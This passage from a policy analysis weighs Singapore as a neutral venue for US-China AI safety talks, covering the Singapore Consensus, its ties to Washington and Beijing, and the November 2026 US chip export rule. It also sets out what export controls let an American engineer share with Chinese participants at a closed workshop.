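The process cannot establish as much agreement as the word "consensus" implies. The committee chose the starting text, and the organisers decided whom to invite. The paper describes rounds of comments and revisions but no vote, and it includes no list of objections. The conference's own page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, says the aim is to "demonstrate substantial consensus", which suggests that the organisers expected to find agreement before the meeting began.

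Many of the leading figures also already knew each other's views. The four scientists who convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 all sat on the 2026 steering committee, and three of them had helped to plan the 2025 meeting. When they reach similar conclusions in Venice and Singapore, we learn little about the views of Chinese or American scientists who took part in neither.

The 2026 text covers research on child safety, fraud-prone agents and users' mental health as well as loss of control of AI. Seven contributors came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. People who think fears of losing control distract from present harms could reasonably suspect a tilt, though the range of topics counts against it. Company employees who might have objected to a one-sided list also took part.

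Another weakness is the list's length. The 2025 edition has dozens of topics, and the 2026 edition adds more. It singles out the most urgent ones, but nobody had to say what a funder should cut to pay for them. Two governments with a fixed budget for joint research would have to make that choice, and the Consensus would help them less than its title suggests.

### Has it changed what anyone does?

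The participants made no commitments, so the list's effect depends on whether funders, laboratories or governments act on it. There is little public evidence that they have. Teo said in May 2026 that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the global research projects in the Consensus, but she named no donor and gave no amount. No published grant appears to cite the Consensus as its reason.

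Some Singaporean spending from this period has no clear link to the exchange. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) offers up to S$1.2 million per project for work that combines technical and social research, but the programme announced this on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first exchange. The S$1 billion plan followed in January 2026, with no stated connection to the Consensus.

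The exchange's effect on the laboratories is harder to judge. CNA reports that in September 2026 Teo welcomed an OpenAI article on safety standards that had mentioned Singapore's safety institute. The mention is some recognition for the institute, but it does not show whether OpenAI changed its research. In her speech to the second exchange, Teo did not name a laboratory or government that had changed course because of the first, although it was an obvious occasion to do so.

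Singapore itself has brought the work into official settings. Teo mentioned the exchange at a UN meeting on AI governance, according to the *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, and Singapore is working with partners including the UN Development Programme to link the two. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have used the Consensus in their own talks. The obvious opportunity to do so is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected in November 2026. American and Chinese specialists have already written down a fair part of the agenda for it.

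## Singapore's ties to Washington and Beijing, and what they do to its neutrality

Singapore buys its most advanced fighter aircraft from the United States and trades more with China than with any other country. Its leaders refuse to choose between the two. A host with interests on both sides can still be useful if neither guest fears that the other could turn the host against it. This assurance became harder to give in November 2026, when Washington began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore.

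### Defence and trade

In November 1990, Lee Kuan Yew signed a memorandum that gave American forces regular use of an air base and naval wharves in Singapore. The US Navy moved a logistics command there two years later, as it left the Philippines. Singapore then built a naval base at Changi that can take an American aircraft carrier. In September 2019, Trump and Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, extended the memorandum to 2035. Singaporean pilots train at American bases, and Singapore has ordered 20 F-35 fighters.

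Singapore and the United States aren't allies, because neither has promised to defend the other. In 2003 Singapore turned down an offer to become a "major non-NATO ally", a status that Japan and Australia hold. It also has a defence agreement with China, which the two governments expanded within a month of the 2019 extension of US access to Singaporean bases. That agreement provides for exercises and regular meetings but doesn't let Chinese forces use the bases, so Singapore's military ties clearly favour Washington.

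Singapore's economic ties to the two countries are more even. China has been its largest trading partner since 2013, with goods trade worth well over US$100 billion a year, compared with about US$89 billion with the United States in 2024. But American companies have invested more than US$300 billion in Singapore, more than companies from any other country. Teo put the number of these American companies at about 6,000, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all recently announced new activities there.

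Both powers have put pressure on Singapore. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles returning from training in Taiwan. Beijing protested about Singapore's military links with Taiwan, and Hong Kong kept the vehicles for two months. In April 2025, Trump put a 10 per cent tariff on Singaporean goods, although the United States had a free trade agreement and a trade surplus with Singapore.

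Wong describes Singapore as neither pro-American nor pro-Chinese, but pro-Singapore. It still takes sides in some disputes. In 2022 it imposed its own sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine, because a small state has an interest in the rule that large ones may not invade their neighbours. Deciding case by case allows Singapore to work with both the United States and China, but neither can be sure in advance what it will decide.

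### Two AI coalitions

In December 2025 Singapore became a founding signatory of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. By September 2026 the group had 24 members, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. China has since set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that began on 16 July 2026 with 29 members. WAICO deals with development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and offers to help developing countries build up their own AI.

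China invited Singapore to join a China-led AI bloc. Teo told Parliament on 9 September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China, as The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) reports. She thought it "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons between individual initiatives", because what mattered was the whole relationship with each partner. Her argument is reasonable, since a supply-chain group and a body that writes standards do different things, but it also suits the government, which has joined only one of them.

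Washington may not let countries belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report of 16 August that American officials were preparing to tell a dozen countries they would lose their place in Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese one. It also cites the South China Morning Post, which reported that Chinese officials had lobbied South-East Asian governments heavily and offered "exclusive privileges" to those that joined. Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are founding members of WAICO, while the Philippines is in Pax Silica.

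Singapore does not appear to have announced by 4 December 2026 whether it will join WAICO. Delay probably suits it as a host. WAICO works on technical standards, a subject close to that of a technical dialogue, so if Singapore joined, American delegates might object to a Singaporean official chairing a session on how to test models. If it refused, it would belong only to the American group, Pax Silica. So far, belonging only to that group has not kept Chinese specialists away. Chinese companies took part in Singapore's scientific exchange on AI safety for the first time five months after the country signed up to Pax Silica.

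### Megaspeed

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies got round this by renting time on the same chips in South-East Asian data centres. American officials also suspect that some chips sent to the region were then smuggled to China, and their best-known suspect is a Singaporean company.

Megaspeed runs data centres in Malaysia and, over two years, bought more than US$4.8 billion of chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

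Teo said Singapore had already begun its own inquiry in February 2025, and that officials realised only around June that an American agency was also interested in Megaspeed. They suspect false declarations about the movement of servers. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. Teo added that Supermicro, the American company that made the servers, gave very little information.

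The record suggests that Singapore did not simply ignore the Megaspeed case, though the company bought a great many chips before Singapore acted. Each government now has a complaint about the other's role in the case, and neither inquiry is finished.

### The November chip rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to close both routes. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files certain reports, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

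The rule also restricts renting chips. Suppliers need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

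The rule's timing and authorship were awkward for the AI talks with Beijing. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also been the main US official speaking on the AI dialogue, so Chinese negotiators are dealing with the head of a department that helped write the rule.

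The enforcement provisions matter more than the paperwork for Singapore's standing as a host. BIS promises to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and threatens them with import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* adds that officials will base licence decisions partly on how effective a country's own export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS. So Singaporean companies are more likely to get chips if their government works closely with American investigators.

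Singapore responded cautiously. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (The Business Times, *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, on 17 November. Wong has since said his government can facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore (The Straits Times, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

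Wong's offer concerns only chips, but a Chinese company that rents computers in Singapore may also send engineers to a workshop there. It could reasonably ask whether a government that helps American officials inspect the computers would also tell them about the engineers. Singapore could address this concern by promising in writing, before a meeting, not to share participants' names or what they said.

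On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, tried to reassure the region. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," he said, and promised that trustworthy customers would keep their access to American technology. His tone was much warmer than the Commerce Department's two weeks earlier, but the licence requirement stayed in place. Helberg also said he was very impressed by Singapore's cooperation with the new controls. Because the controls are aimed at China, this praise is awkward for Singapore as a neutral host, even if it is welcome to a US trading partner.

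### What an American may say in Singapore

Even a neutral host can't change what the participants' own governments let them say. American export controls cover know-how as well as goods, and they apply to American technology wherever it is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* defines a "deemed export" as sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States. Sharing it with a foreign person abroad may be an export or a re-export.

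Some rules also apply to Americans abroad. In 2022 BIS barred Americans ("U.S. persons" in the legal wording), "wherever located", from helping Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, as Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still includes a procedure for licensing certain kinds of support by Americans.

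Suppose that an American engineer who tests models for a company in San Francisco attends a closed workshop in Singapore. There she meets a professor from a Chinese university and an engineer from Huawei, who is representing his company. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The university is not on it. What she may tell them depends on the information and on who is listening:

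| What she wants to share | With the professor | With the Huawei engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper on model testing | No licence | No licence |
| Her company's unpublished testing method | Usually no licence | Licence |
| The unpublished weights of its model | Usually no licence | Licence |
| Know-how for making advanced AI chips | Probably a licence | Licence |

The regulations don't cover information that is already freely available to the public, so she can discuss the paper and the Singapore Consensus with anybody. But if the Huawei engineer asks how her team got a result and the answer isn't in the paper, this exception doesn't cover her reply.

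A closed workshop makes this worse, because the secrecy that lets people speak candidly also removes a legal protection. A conference talk counts as publication if the interested public can generally attend, but an invitation-only session with a confidentiality rule doesn't. The safest course is to put the method online before discussing it at the workshop, though her company may have good reasons not to publish it.

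Most unpublished methods of testing a model are not on any list of controlled technology, so she can usually describe them to the professor. Exceptions include tests that involve knowledge of how to build hacking tools. Huawei's listing is much broader and covers even ordinary know-how, if the regulations apply to that know-how at all. Telling an employee who attends the workshop on Huawei's behalf will probably count as telling Huawei.

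In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Giving weights to Huawei would still be a different matter. In practice, her employer would refuse to give the weights to either man.

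BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that organisations with Chinese headquarters need a licence for advanced computing items even when they are outside China. Conversations with individuals about chip technology may be exempt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022) read the original chip rules as letting Americans share this technology with Chinese persons outside China. Relying on that four-year-old reading would be risky, especially when talking to a professor who is about to fly home to a Chinese university.

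Choosing Singapore also makes it harder to share chip know-how. The November rule covers technology related to the chips as well as the chips themselves, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The engineer may therefore need a licence to share that technology with the workshop's Singaporean chair. Most discussions of AI safety don't require explaining how to make a chip, but talks on verification might, because one way to check what a rival is training is to monitor the chips it uses.

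Organisers also need to know who owns a participant's employer. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). Organisers now have to find out whether Washington has prolonged the suspension.

This problem has already come up in Singapore. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was added to the US Entity List in March 2025, a month before it took part in the first scientific exchange, and Huawei took part in the second. The exchange was fairly safe because it produced a public document about research priorities, but a session comparing unpublished tests would be riskier.

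### Ways round the problem

Washington has made an exception for technical meetings with Huawei before. After it listed the company in 2019, some American engineers stopped contributing to international standards bodies because they weren't sure what they could say in front of Huawei's staff. The Commerce Department changed its rules in 2020 to let them take part, and widened the exception in 2022. The exception covers less sensitive technology and work on standards meant for publication. A dialogue to develop a common format for reporting AI tests might qualify, but its organisers would be wise to get confirmation from BIS first.

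The law also leaves some room for joint tests on rented computers. A Chinese laboratory could evaluate a model on a few dozen chips in Singapore and stay far below the threshold of about 750. Lawyers might still hesitate because, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now claims its rules have forbidden supplying such computing power to Chinese companies since 2023. Many in the industry had thought it was legal.

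Like American law, China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology, and it applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreigners. The Huawei engineer would need to clear his remarks with the Chinese authorities. The two governments could give their specialists matching written permissions that list the subjects they may discuss. Singapore could suggest this and pass drafts between them, but it can't issue either permission.

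### Working with both sides

Singapore's relations with Beijing do not seem to have suffered from its cooperation with Washington. On 21 November, five days after the chip rule, Wong met China's premier, Li Qiang, in Beijing, and the two countries welcomed the start of talks to upgrade their free trade agreement. The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* reports that Wong wanted Singapore to remain a place where companies can test and use technology from any country, and that he gave self-driving cars as an example. Two Chinese companies already run trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

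Wong conceded that some separation may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end technology. Frontier AI is among the most sensitive technologies, so the example of the cars is weak evidence that Singapore could stay open to both sides' most advanced models. Wong was confident that Trump and Xi both understood Singapore's position, and said it would have room to manoeuvre "so long as the two superpowers do not collide with one another". But a neutral venue is most valuable when relations are bad, which by Wong's account is when Singapore would have the least room to manoeuvre.

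Singapore's best evidence of balance on AI itself comes from routine comparisons of technical documents. Its officials have compared AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework, with the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. IMDA, the Singaporean agency that helps to run the scientific exchange, has also completed a comparison with CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry. In these comparisons, officials note which requirements in two documents match, so that a company that has satisfied one document knows what it still has to do for the other.

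Through the mappings, Singaporean officials have studied what both the United States and China expect of AI developers, and they know people on each side who can explain the wording. Those officials would be useful in a technical dialogue, where the two delegations could otherwise spend days on the meaning of a word like "safety". CAICT's participation also suggests that Beijing is comfortable with Singapore as a technical partner, at least on a subject that reveals nothing sensitive. The mappings don't show that the United States and China agree, however. The two exercises may not even have used the same Singaporean document, in which case nobody could compare the American and Chinese texts just by matching each to Singapore's.

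Singapore will chair ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, in 2027. It will host the group's main meetings with outside powers, including the East Asia Summit, which both the United States and China attend. Officials from both countries will therefore have ordinary reasons to visit Singapore, and a few AI specialists could travel with them without attracting much notice.

The chairmanship also has drawbacks for a host, however. The chair has to guide the wording of joint statements on the South China Sea, where China has disputes with several ASEAN members. If Beijing disliked the wording, it could retaliate against other meetings in Singapore. The members are also divided between the two AI coalitions, and Teo told Parliament that ASEAN has no common position on either coalition.

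### Switzerland as the alternative

Switzerland has fewer ties that could cast doubt on its neutrality. It is legally neutral, hosts no American forces, and isn't one of the five countries whose chips now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. The US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has less power over the Swiss government than over Singapore's.

Switzerland also faces some pressure. It too has ordered F-35s, and in August 2025 Trump put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, which he lowered only after months of negotiation. Switzerland has also had a free trade agreement with China since 2014, so, like Singapore, it has something to lose with both Washington and Beijing.

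For the engineer in the example, moving the workshop to Geneva would change very little. She might no longer need a licence to discuss chips with the chair, but Huawei would still be on the Entity List and she still couldn't share her unpublished methods with its engineer. The Chinese participants would also need visas, which Singapore doesn't require of them for short stays.
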